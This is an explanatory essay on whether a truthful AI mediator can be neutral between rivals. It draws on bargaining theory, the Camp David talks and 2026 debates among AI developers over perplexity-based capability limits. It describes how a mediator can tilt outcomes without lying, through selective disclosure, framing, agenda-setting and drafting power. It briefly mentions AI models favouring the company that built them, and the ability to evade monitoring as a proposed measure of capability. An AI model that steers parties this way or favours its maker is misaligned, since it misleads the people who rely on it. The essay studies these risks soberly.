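# Truthful AI mediators in negotiations between rivals and the problem of neutrality

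## What a mediator does and why honesty does not make it neutral

A mediator is a third party that helps others reach an agreement but cannot impose one, unlike an arbitrator, whose decision the parties have promised in advance to obey. Mediators work between governments, between employers and unions, and between buyers and sellers disputing a refund. They commonly carry information between parties who will not talk directly or do not believe each other, summarize what each has said, and set the agenda. They often also propose terms, from a compromise on a single point to a draft of the whole agreement. A facilitator does a related job, managing a group's discussion without necessarily proposing outcomes.

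Researchers have suggested that AI systems could mediate, even in high-stakes negotiations. One attraction is that people could test such a system for truthfulness far more thoroughly than they can test a diplomat. But a mediator that never says anything false can still favor one side through what information it passes on, how it words it, which issues it raises first and which deal it drafts. Most of the evidence on AI mediators comes from matters much smaller than a treaty, and it is uncertain how well it applies to bitter rivals.

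### Why rivals might want a mediator

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are a current example of rivals with something to agree on. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued that developers need shared rules so that the cautious do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models that September, "at a real competitive cost", according to the statement, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer in this position may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but still like slowing down alone least of all.

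Two such developers could both gain from a deal and still fail to make one. Each knows how far along its own models are and how much a given limit would hurt it, and each has reason to keep this from the other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the company's internal measurements of its models gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, though he judged that drawback acceptable (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Each side also has an incentive to exaggerate how much every concession would hurt it, so that it gets more in return. And when one side proposes terms, the other has reason to wonder why its rival likes them.

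A mediator can ease all of this. If A would accept two inspections a year and B would be satisfied with one, a mediator that has heard both in confidence can tell them that a deal is possible, and neither has to reveal its limit first. It can also suggest a compromise that neither company wants to be seen proposing.

Evans and colleagues (2021) argued in *Truthful AI* that a truthful AI could act as a trusted third party and broker deals between humans. The forum post announcing the paper also gave better coordination as one reason to raise standards of truthfulness for AI while the technology was young.

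Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it says what it believes. A system with mistaken beliefs can therefore be honest and still be wrong. They focus on truthfulness, which outsiders can check against the world without first working out what, if anything, a machine believes. Because no speaker is always right, they proposed that a standard should target "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

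They also distinguished a narrow version of truthfulness from a broad one. The narrow version rules out false statements but allows the system to stay silent. The broad version also rules out misleading people with true statements. Mediators need some freedom to stay silent because they hold confidences. If a mediator told each side everything it knew about the other, both would soon stop confiding in it. A truthful mediator, then, says only what it believes is true, but may stay silent or choose which truths to tell.

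### Three good deals and no neutral choice

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are negotiating over how much of their research to hand over to AI systems. If the talks fail, both carry on as before, which counts as a score of 0 for each. The talks have produced three possible packages, each combining a limit on automated research with rules for inspection. Each developer's score for a package is how much it would gain compared with no deal.

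| Package | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 6 | 26 | 120 | 6 |
| Q | 14 | 9 | 23 | 126 | 9 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 |

Both developers do better under any of these packages than with no deal. Going from P to Q, A loses 6 points and B gains 3. Going from Q to R, A loses another 4 and B gains 1. So each package is efficient among the three, because switching to another would help one developer and hurt the other. A mediator could recommend any of them and truthfully say that it beats no deal for both developers and that no other package is better for both.

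Which should it recommend? One respectable answer is the package with the largest total gain, and that is P. Philosophers call this the utilitarian rule. Another is to protect whichever party gains least, a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, and that leads to R. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over no deal:

(value to A − A's no-deal value) × (value to B − B's no-deal value)

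The product is largest for Q. Roughly, Nash's rule accepts a trade when one side's gain is proportionally bigger than the other side's loss. Moving from P to Q raises B's value by half and lowers A's by less than a third, so the rule accepts it. Moving from Q to R lowers A's value by over a quarter and raises B's by only a ninth, so the rule rejects it. All three rules apply the same formula to A and B, but the choice of rule determines which side does better.

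The sum and the minimum also make sense only if A's points and B's points measure the same thing, and two companies' preferences have no obvious common unit. If all of B's scores are multiplied by five, P becomes (20, 30), Q becomes (14, 45) and R becomes (10, 50). This changes the scale but not what B wants. Yet the two rules swap winners: R now has the largest sum, 60 against 59 for Q and 50 for P, and P has the largest minimum, 20 against 14 for Q and 10 for R. Nash's rule still leads to Q, because multiplying every product by five doesn't change their order.

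Designers of real systems face the same choice. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Georgina Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an early Google DeepMind system for drafting statements that a group can endorse. Its designers tried rules for combining people's preferences that ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian. The paper calls it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's, and warns that doing so rewards people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. A later version used only each person's ranking of the options, as in a ranked-choice election. The paper describes the rule for combining preferences as a transparent lever that designers could set, for example, to amplify a minority.

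Rankings are a sensible way around the problem of units when there are many voters, but here, with only two rivals, they can't decide between the packages. A ranks the packages P, Q, R and B ranks them R, Q, P, so a vote between any two packages is tied one to one.

Nash's rule has a weakness of its own, because it depends on what each party would get if the talks failed. If A's no-deal value rises from 0 to 3, the products become 102 for P, 99 for Q and 70 for R, so the recommendation moves to P, A's favorite. If A's value stays at 0 but B could get 7 by walking away, B would reject P outright, and R would beat Q by 30 to 28. Each developer therefore gains by persuading the mediator that it can do well without a deal. A mediator can at best make an educated guess about how well a company would fare in an unrestrained AI race, and even a guess made in good faith can shift the result.

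### Four ways to favor a side without a false word

We have assumed so far that everyone can see the whole table. In actual talks, the mediator may be the only one who has seen both columns, which gives it a good deal of discretion.

A truthful mediator can influence the outcome by selecting which facts to share. To persuade B to accept P, it can tell B that P is worth 6 points more than walking away and leave out that R would be worth 10. It might also share evidence that B's fallback is weak but withhold similar evidence about A's.

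Framing is the choice of words, comparisons and measures used to present true facts. P creates the greatest total benefit and gives B less than a quarter of it. R splits the gains equally, and its total value is 6 points lower than P's. A mediator could open its summary with any of these facts, and each would give the parties a different starting point for discussion.

Agenda-setting means deciding which issues and options the parties consider, and in what order. The parties may never discuss R, or ideas from outside the table. Suppose A could compensate B with money, losing one point for each point B gains. Then P plus a payment worth 5 would give A 15 and B 11, and both would prefer this to Q or R. If the mediator never mentions payments and the parties settle on P, A keeps those 5 points. The order matters too, because negotiators dislike reopening what they have settled. Once they have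 fixed the research limit on terms that suit A, B has less to trade with when they discuss inspections.

A mediator also has proposal power, the influence that comes from writing the draft the parties respond to. Suppose the mediator drafts P and the parties agree that any change requires the consent of both. B asks for Q, and A refuses because Q would cost it 6 points. B asks for R, and A refuses again. B must now choose between P, which gives it 6 points, and no deal, which gives it 0, so it does better to take P. If the mediator had started with R, A would have had to settle for 10 points because B would have refused any change. Under this rule, the first efficient draft survives every proposal to replace it with another of the three packages, even if the mediator never argues for it.

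A stricter standard of truthfulness would narrow some of these gaps. A mediator held to the broad version could not leave B with the impression that P was the best B could hope for. Evans and colleagues also describe "truthfulness amplification", in which a user asks a truthful system follow-up questions to find out whether its earlier answers were misleading. B might ask whether there is a package that B would like better than P and that A would still prefer to no deal. The mediator would have to say yes or decline to answer, and B could learn something even from a refusal.

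But A can ask the same sort of question. If both keep asking, they end up with the full table and neither is misled, but they still have three packages to choose from. Broad truthfulness counters selection and framing, but it does much less about the agenda and the draft, because a mediator can put P forward first without misleading anybody about P.

### What "neutral" can mean

People who ask for a neutral mediator may mean different things. Some mean neutrality of intent, where the mediator does not care which agreement the parties reach. Others mean neutrality of procedure, where the mediator gives both sides the same time, asks them the same questions and applies the same rules. Still others mean neutrality of outcome, where the mediator's presence does not shift the terms toward either party.

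A mediator can have no preference between A and B, and handle their papers identically, yet still favor one of them in its recommendations. If it always recommends the agreement with the largest total gain, it will side with whichever party has more to gain. If that is usually the larger company, the smaller one will repeatedly do badly. Conversely, a mediator that privately wants A to win might still produce balanced agreements, because the rules of the talks leave it no room to do anything else.

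Outcomes matter most to a party deciding whether to accept a mediator, so the most useful definition of neutrality is based on them. A mediator is neutral if it does not systematically move the outcome toward one party, measured against a stated baseline. The effect must be systematic because a single lopsided deal proves little, as the facts of the case may have been lopsided. The baseline must be stated because a shift can only be measured from a starting point. A mediator that brings about Q has moved the talks 4 points in A's favor if the baseline is R, but 6 points against A if the baseline is P.

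Defensible baselines include the deal the parties would have reached on their own and an equal division of the gains. One could also run the same talks twice with the parties' names exchanged and see whether the recommendation follows the name. This test suits AI systems because people can run them many times on the same case, and it would expose a model that favors the company that built it, a tendency researchers have looked for directly. It would not expose the problem with the sum rule. If the names of A and B were exchanged, a mediator using that rule would still recommend whatever suits the party with 20 points at stake, so it would pass the test while always favoring the same kind of party.

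### An honest source can still look biased

People seem to distinguish between lying and being biased. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty (2020) tested this in a series of experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Earlier research had mostly treated bias as part of untrustworthiness or had left it out. In an experiment that Courthouse News described, 169 undergraduates read an invented story about an Ebola outbreak in the Congo, in which aid workers had to decide whether to send scarce resources to the rural village where it began or to a larger city nearby. One worker, Roger, recommended the village. Some of the students also learned that he had once served there in the Peace Corps, and only they found his recommendation less credible. According to Wallace, the characters all came across as very honest, knowledgeable about their work and trying their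 best to contain the outbreak. The students who knew Roger's history thought it affected his judgment.

Wallace gives the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Most people think grandmothers are honest, but they smile and do not believe her.

An AI mediator that one of the parties built would be in something like Roger's position. B could accept that every statement it makes is true and still discount its preference for P because A trained it. Even perfect proof of truthfulness would not remove this doubt. The experiment is a modest guide here, since the students had nothing at stake and were judging one man's advice in a short story. Negotiators whose companies' futures were at stake would probably be quicker to suspect bias, though they would also have more chances to check.

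Wallace pointed out that a biased but honest source at least helps people understand the side it supports, while an untrustworthy one may never be that useful. B might get a fair account of A's reasoning from A's own system. B might not let that system write the draft, though rivals have sometimes accepted mediators whose leanings they knew.

### A yardstick in dispute

The trouble with choosing a rule appears in present-day talks about AI before anyone has proposed a numerical limit, because developers first need a way to measure AI. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman took up the suggestion eight days later, and Constantin quotes them describing perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

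Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, average over a long text and reverse the sign. The result is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability of each actual token), for a text of N tokens

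Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The proposal concerns loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki wrote that he expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

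Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He also listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards models for doing tasks well. Second, developers could easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from what people intend.

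Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart.

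Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...*, tried to estimate how much the measure misses. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, he estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the leading edge (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the big companies' private models, which he says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

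The two companies are closer on the facts than this may suggest. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had himself named advances outside pretraining and comparison between developers as difficulties. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, adding the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other measures, including the share of AI research that AI performs and how a company divides its computing power.

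A truthful mediator could report any of these quantities, but limits based on them would restrict different companies. A cap on loss has the most effect on a developer whose progress comes from pretraining, while a cap on the finished model's capability also restricts one that relies on reinforcement learning. These differences come from the measures themselves, whatever people's reasons for suggesting them.

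Even the unit of counting can favor one side. David Manheim observed on the day of Pachocki's post that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The loss per token is 0.70 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Manheim (2026) wrote in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any fixed bar. Three OpenAI employees quickly answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, since dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Manheim still objected that a good-faith effort at a common rule should not leave the other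 side to explain why the rule needs correcting to be fair. This is a small example of proposal power, which can operate without any ill will.

Nobody has yet taken on settling such questions. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies respected it. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its flaws, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. That party would have to choose the texts on which to score every company's models, and they think it could assemble one shared set fairly easily.

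## Mediators with a stake: Camp David and the theory of biased mediation

In September 1978, Egypt and Israel negotiated through the United States, a mediator with strong interests of its own. Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in thirty years, and Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967. President Jimmy Carter invited Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. After twelve days they signed two framework agreements. The first was for a peace treaty that would return Sinai to Egypt, which the two countries signed in 1979. The second covered the wider conflict, including the future of the West Bank and Gaza, though no Palestinian delegation took part in the talks.

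A mediator with a stake cares which agreement the parties reach, not only whether they reach one. Some political scientists have argued that such a mediator can be more useful than a neutral one, because the parties have more reason to believe it. If so, this matters a good deal for AI mediators, whose truthfulness people might be able to test.

### What the United States wanted

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, set out a strategy for the summit in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He wrote that Carter would have to "control the proceedings from the outset". Brzezinski worried about Soviet influence in the Middle East, and he counted oil and cooperation with moderate governments among the American interests at stake. He also listed the minimum concessions Carter should accept from each leader. Begin would have to agree that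 the principle of withdrawal applied on every front and accept a moratorium on organized settlement in the West Bank and Gaza. Sadat would have to accept less than an Israeli commitment to full withdrawal and give up the demand for an independent Palestinian state.

The memorandum included threats. If Israel blocked progress, Carter would tell the American public how much aid it had received ($10 billion since 1973) and publish the American view of a fair settlement. Egypt stood to lose its special relationship with Washington. Brzezinski also thought the Israelis might suspect collusion if Sadat proved more flexible than Begin, so he suggested that Carter could discreetly ask Sadat not to accept American suggestions too quickly. It would help American credibility to be "seen to be pressing both sides". Anyone who judged the mediator by how evenly it pressed the two leaders in public would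 have been relying on a partly staged display.

Before the leaders arrived, Carter wrote his own notes, which the State Department's historians published as *Personal Note Prepared by President Carter*. Under the heading "We have already decided" he listed full Egyptian sovereignty in Sinai, an Israeli security presence in the West Bank and no independent Palestinian state. It is unclear whether "we" meant the Americans or all three leaders. A separate list gives inducements for Israel, including technology transfers, more credit for buying arms and a mutual defense pact.

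### A single draft

Sadat opened on September 6 with a demanding paper, but he also gave Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make, according to the notes to the *Draft Summary of Meetings* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The Center for Israel Education (2018), introducing a *Memorandum of Israeli Delegation Consultation with US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, explains that Sadat trusted Carter to press the Israelis as he saw fit. The next morning Begin complained that Sadat's paper read like a victor's terms to the defeated. Carter, who already had Sadat's list of concessions, replied that the paper contained Egypt's maximum demands and asked the Israelis to trust him.

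Two bitter meetings between the leaders followed that day, and they rarely met afterwards. Carter carried proposals between them, and his team wrote a draft agreement. The Americans collected each side's objections to the draft and revised it, a method that negotiators call the single-text procedure. Neither side has to accept its rival's paper. Each can ask for changes without making a formal concession, and the mediator decides which changes to include.

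The Americans showed their draft to the Israelis before the Egyptians, and the order mattered. The Israelis saw it on the afternoon of September 10, and the Americans spent from 9:30 that evening until 3 in the morning hearing their objections and rewriting parts of it. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance recorded on a master copy which Israeli changes to accept. Carter took Sadat through the revised version later that morning, so the first text the Egyptians saw already contained Israeli amendments. By evening Egypt's foreign minister, Mohamed Kamel, and his colleagues were telling Vance that the text retreated from earlier American positions and dealt inadequately with the Palestinians. On September 13 Carter redrafted it with one legal adviser from each delegation, Aharon Barak and Osama el-Baz, for almost nine hours, then for two more after dinner.

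For Sinai, Carter reversed the order. He wrote a separate draft by hand and showed it first to Sadat, who asked him to change the timetable and the width of a demilitarized zone. The Israelis received the draft only after that.

The first draft of the main text, which Assistant Secretary of State Harold Saunders wrote on September 9, gives an idea of what the parties were able to change. *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State* included the phrase "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", taken from a United Nations resolution. Begin objected to this at length. The signed framework omitted the phrase but referred to the whole resolution, whose preamble contains it. The draft also barred new Israeli settlements "during these negotiations", words that Vance bracketed on his copy. The signed text contained no freeze. Carter believed that Begin had promised one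 for as long as the talks on Palestinian self-government lasted, while Begin maintained that he had promised three months. The parties could not agree on Jerusalem, so they replaced the draft's paragraph with letters in which each leader stated his position. The Jewish Virtual Library reproduces these in *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed at the Camp David Meeting*.

Egypt did better on Sinai. Begin told Brzezinski that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. Carter tried to leave the question for later talks, but Sadat would discuss only when the settlers would leave, not whether they would. In the end Begin let his parliament decide, and it voted to remove the settlers.

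Either leader could still refuse to sign, and Sadat nearly went home on September 15. He told Vance that he could not easily sign a text with Carter alone, because it would become the starting point for further concessions in any later negotiation. A mediator's draft can influence future talks even if the current ones collapse.

### Who thought the mediator was biased

Complaints began before the Americans had a draft. One participant protested on September 8 that the United States had moved from mediating to taking sides, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, a diary of the summit. Kamel's complaint about the revised text came three days later. In 2005, Aaron David Miller, a longtime State Department adviser on Arab–Israeli talks, wrote that American officials, himself included, had too often acted as Israel's lawyer. He wrote mainly about the 1990s and the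 second Camp David summit, in 2000, and objected in particular to the habit of checking proposals with Israel first.

Carter's private feelings in 1978 seem to have been the opposite. He told Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, that Begin was unreasonable and the obstacle to peace. Whether the outcome favored Israel depends on the baseline. The main text was closer to Israel's position than earlier American positions had been, as the Egyptians said, but compared with the situation before the talks, Israel gave up the whole of Sinai in return for a peace both countries wanted. The record is also incomplete. American notes from the summit are summaries, and the Center for Israel Education points out in *September 11, 1978* that Israeli transcripts of the same conversations contain material missing from them.

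The case does show that a country can accept a mediator with close ties to its rival. Sadat wanted a mediator who could get Israel to make concessions, and the United States, which gave Israel aid, was better placed to do so than a neutral country. But it is hard to say how much of the agreement came from the mediator's information and drafting, and how much from its money and threats. An AI mediator could normally offer only information and drafting.

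### Why a mediator that only wants peace may not be believed

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd offered a non-financial explanation for why a mediator's bias is useful. He asked when a party should believe a mediator who tells it to back down because its opponent will fight.

Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A can demand 0.8 of it or 0.5. If B is weak, it will accept either demand. If B is strong, it will accept a demand for 0.5 but fight a demand for 0.8, and the war will leave A with 0.3. B knows whether it is strong, but A knows only the odds.

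Let the chance that B is strong be 0.4. If A demands 0.8, its expected share is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

This beats the 0.5 that A could have for certain, so A demands 0.8 and war follows 40% of the time. Now add a mediator that knows B's type, tells A the truth and is believed. A demands 0.8 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one. There is no war, and A's expected share rises to

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

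A strong B also gains, since it prefers half the prize to a war, and a weak B gets 0.2 either way.

The trouble is getting A to believe the mediator. In Kydd's model the mediator's information can be wrong, so suppose that it identifies B's type correctly nine times out of ten. When it judges B to be weak, there is still about a 7% chance that B is strong. If it reports "weak", A demands 0.8 and runs that risk of war. If it reports "strong", A asks for 0.5 and there is no risk at all. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say "strong" whatever it has found. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning, demands 0.8, and is back to a 40% chance of war. (The temptation depends on the mediator's doubt. If it were certain that B was weak, the truth would be just as safe as the lie.)

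A mediator that favors A has more reason to tell A the truth. Suppose it counts a war as a loss of 1 and multiplies A's share by a weight for how much it cares about A. After judging B weak, it can tell the truth and give A an expected 0.77 at a 7% risk of war, or lie and give A 0.5 at no risk. It prefers the truth if the weight is above roughly 0.26. After judging B strong, it has no reason to lie either, because pushing A into a probable war would be bad for A. So A can believe it in both cases. Kydd also found an upper limit to this bias, above which the mediator urges A to make demands that A would think reckless if it had the same information.

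Kydd's 2002 draft of the article illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig privately sympathized with Britain, and General Galtieri told Haig's envoy, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade Slobodan Milošević of Serbia that NATO was ready to invade over Kosovo. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milošević had reason to believe the warning. The comparison is suggestive, but NATO had also been bombing Serbia for more than two months by then.

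Kydd argues that B would agree to a mediator that favors A because refusing would look bad. If everyone expects the parties to accept mediation, a refusal suggests that B is hiding weakness, and A will raise its demand. Accepting gives B a chance that the mediator will report it as strong. The argument depends on social expectations, because B would have good reason to refuse if people took refusal as a sign of strength.

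### Honesty removes one reason for bias

In Kydd's argument, A wants a mediator on its side because A cannot check whether a neutral one is lying. If A could verify that a mediator reports what it believes, a mediator that wanted only peace would be as credible as one that favored A.

Kydd considered whether reputation could keep human mediators honest, but saw that a false warning can go undetected. If A lowers its demand after a warning that B will fight, and peace follows, nobody finds out whether the warning was true. With an AI mediator, testers could run it on thousands of invented disputes in which they know whether B would fight, and count its false warnings. They would also need confidence that it behaves the same way in real talks.

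Even perfect honesty can favor a side, however. Change one number in the example and let the chance that B is strong be 0.7. Demanding 0.8 now gives A only

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

so without a mediator A asks for 0.5, B accepts whatever its type, and there is no war. A truthful mediator that reveals B's type cannot improve on that peace. All it does is expose a weak B, which ends up with 0.2 where it would have had 0.5. A's expected share goes up from 0.50 to 0.59, entirely at B's expense. If the mediator is right only nine times out of ten, things are worse, because A will sometimes demand 0.8 from a strong B that the mediator has mistaken for a weak one.

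| Chance that B is strong | Mediator | A's expected share | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.4 | Truthful, always right | 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.4 | Truthful, right 90% of the time | 0.65 | 4% |
| 0.7 | None | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.7 | Truthful, always right | 0.59 | 0% |
| 0.7 | Truthful, right 90% of the time | 0.57 | 7% |

Kydd found the same pattern in his fuller model, where A can choose any demand and B's cost of fighting varies continuously. Mediation raised the risk of war when A was already inclined to make large concessions, left it unchanged in a middle range, and lowered it when A was inclined to demand a lot. He thought mediators were more likely to be called in for stubborn disputes, where they would make no difference or help. That seems plausible for wars, but it would be less reassuring if an AI mediator were cheap enough to use in every negotiation.

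A mediator that speaks up when B is strong can't hide B's weakness by keeping quiet, because A would understand the silence. The mediator has to adopt a disclosure rule before it knows the facts, and the parties will want different rules. When the chance is 0.7, A gains from full disclosure and B from complete silence, so the supposedly open policy favors A.

### What the parties will tell a mediator

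So far we have assumed, without explaining how, that the mediator knows B's type. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2010) conclude that a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it adds nothing, whatever its biases.

In the example, a weak B would tell the mediator that it was strong, since this would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5 if A believed the report. A strong B would say the same thing, so the mediator would learn nothing. B would tell the truth only to a mediator that A was going to ignore. Verifying the mediator's honesty does not help, because B is the one lying.

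Fey and Ramsay proved this for a broad class of negotiations in which each side's secret is its cost of fighting and either side can reject a settlement and go to war. For every result a mediator could produce, they constructed a direct conversation that also produces it. Each side states its cost and a random number. The two numbers together select one of the outcomes the mediator might have recommended, and neither side can rig the draw alone.

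This is a serious problem for the idea that two AI developers could each confide to a mediator the most inspections they would accept. A developer that would accept two a year has reason to say it would accept only one. Designers of AI mediators often promise confidentiality, but that does not remove the incentive to understate if the mediator will use the answer to set terms.

The result need not hold if a mediator has its own source of information. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games with India and Pakistan during a crisis, and told both that a war would not serve them. Fey and Ramsay distinguish facts that an outsider can investigate, such as how much oil lies under disputed land, from a leader's resolve or preferences. For AI developers, a model's capability is like the oil, since outsiders with access to the model can test it.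 How much a company would mind a limit on its research is more like resolve.

The evidence Fey and Ramsay cite mostly supports them. Burcu Savun's 2008 study measured how much mediators knew from diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the countries in conflict. She predicted a 1.4% chance of success for mediators with no such information and 40% for those with a great deal. Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes and found that mediators who only passed information along had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. In an experiment by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 212 students negotiated a simulated border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only carry messages and act as a sounding board did not raise the students' average payoffs, while mediators who could offer rewards and punishments did. But both kinds of mediator made an agreement more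 likely, which counts against the view that a go-between adds nothing.

Piero Gottardi and Claudio Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024) models a negotiation in which the parties do not fully know at the outset what a settlement is worth to them, and private meetings with a mediator help them find out gradually. In the model, a mediator working this way can always bring them to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot.

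### Why the best mediator keeps some things back

In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani reached a much more favorable conclusion about mediators who rely on what the parties tell them. In their model, each party's secret is its strength, which affects how its opponent would fare in a war. Learning B's secret therefore tells A what it would get from fighting as well as whether B will fight, whereas in Fey and Ramsay's setting it tells A only whether B will fight. This means a mediator can influence a party's willingness to settle by keeping it unsure how strong its opponent is.

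Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and each party is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two equally matched parties would then expect 0.40 each from fighting, while a strong party would expect 0.64 against a weak one. Always proposing an equal split fails because a strong party expects 0.52 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength, which is more than the 0.50 it is offered. The best mediator privately asks each party how strong it is, then follows a rule that both know in advance. With these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following rule.

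| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes half each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong party 69% of the time, and half each 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes half each 43% of the time, and otherwise quits, after which they fight |

A strong party that receives a proposal of half cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would fight, expecting 0.64. Without that knowledge, it expects exactly 0.5 from fighting and may as well accept. A weak party gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because its opponent might make the same claim and the two might go to war. It expects 0.45 whether it lies or not. The overall risk of war is 14%.

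If the parties announced their strength directly to each other in a single exchange, a strong party would insist on 0.64 whenever its opponent admitted to being weak. That would make bluffing more tempting, so talks between two strong parties would have to fail more often to deter it, and the risk of war would be 21%. Hörner and colleagues also proved that the mediator does as well as an arbitrator who can impose terms.

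The mediator in this scheme never needs to lie, but it must be able to keep secrets and to walk away. Walking away is hard because two strong parties would both prefer half to the 0.40 they expect from war. But a mediator that always relented would encourage bluffing, and the authors argue that without a firm commitment to quit, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Software may be easier to bind to such a rule than a diplomat, though the people running it would also have to resist the urge to intervene. If a strong party follows up by asking whether its opponent is weak, the mediator must always decline to answer, including when the answer is no.

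Withholding information can also change who gains from peace. In the earlier example with A and B, B has a 0.4 chance of being strong. Suppose the mediator has its own accurate information and advises A to ask for 0.5 whenever B is strong and in 40% of the cases in which B is weak. A should follow this advice, because B is strong in 62.5% of the cases in which A receives it, and demanding 0.8 would bring A only 0.49 on average. This rule prevents war, as full disclosure does, but it lowers A's expected share from 0.68 to 0.61 and raises a weak B's average share from 0.20 to 0.32.

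### When parties accept bias, and how it works out

Lee's *Biased Mediation* studies the choice of mediator directly. When the parties have a lot to hide from each other, they will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too large, and such a mediator can be as effective at securing peace as an unbiased one. The favored party gets a larger share of the resources, and the other gets a better chance of a peaceful settlement. This fits Sadat's choice fairly well. It also means that a mediator's record of reaching agreements is weak evidence of whether it is neutral.

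In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), Andrés Salamanca doubts that bias usually matters much. He objects that Kydd assumes the mediator already has its information, whereas Haig presumably learned of Britain's resolve by talking to the British. In Salamanca's own model, one side has a secret, the other must decide what to do, and the mediator must follow a communication plan that both sides know. In most cases, it makes no difference which side the mediator favors. The exception is when the conflict is sharp but the informed side is unlikely to misrepresent what it knows. A mediator who favors the deciding side can then help, while one who favors the informed side protects that side by passing on nothing useful.

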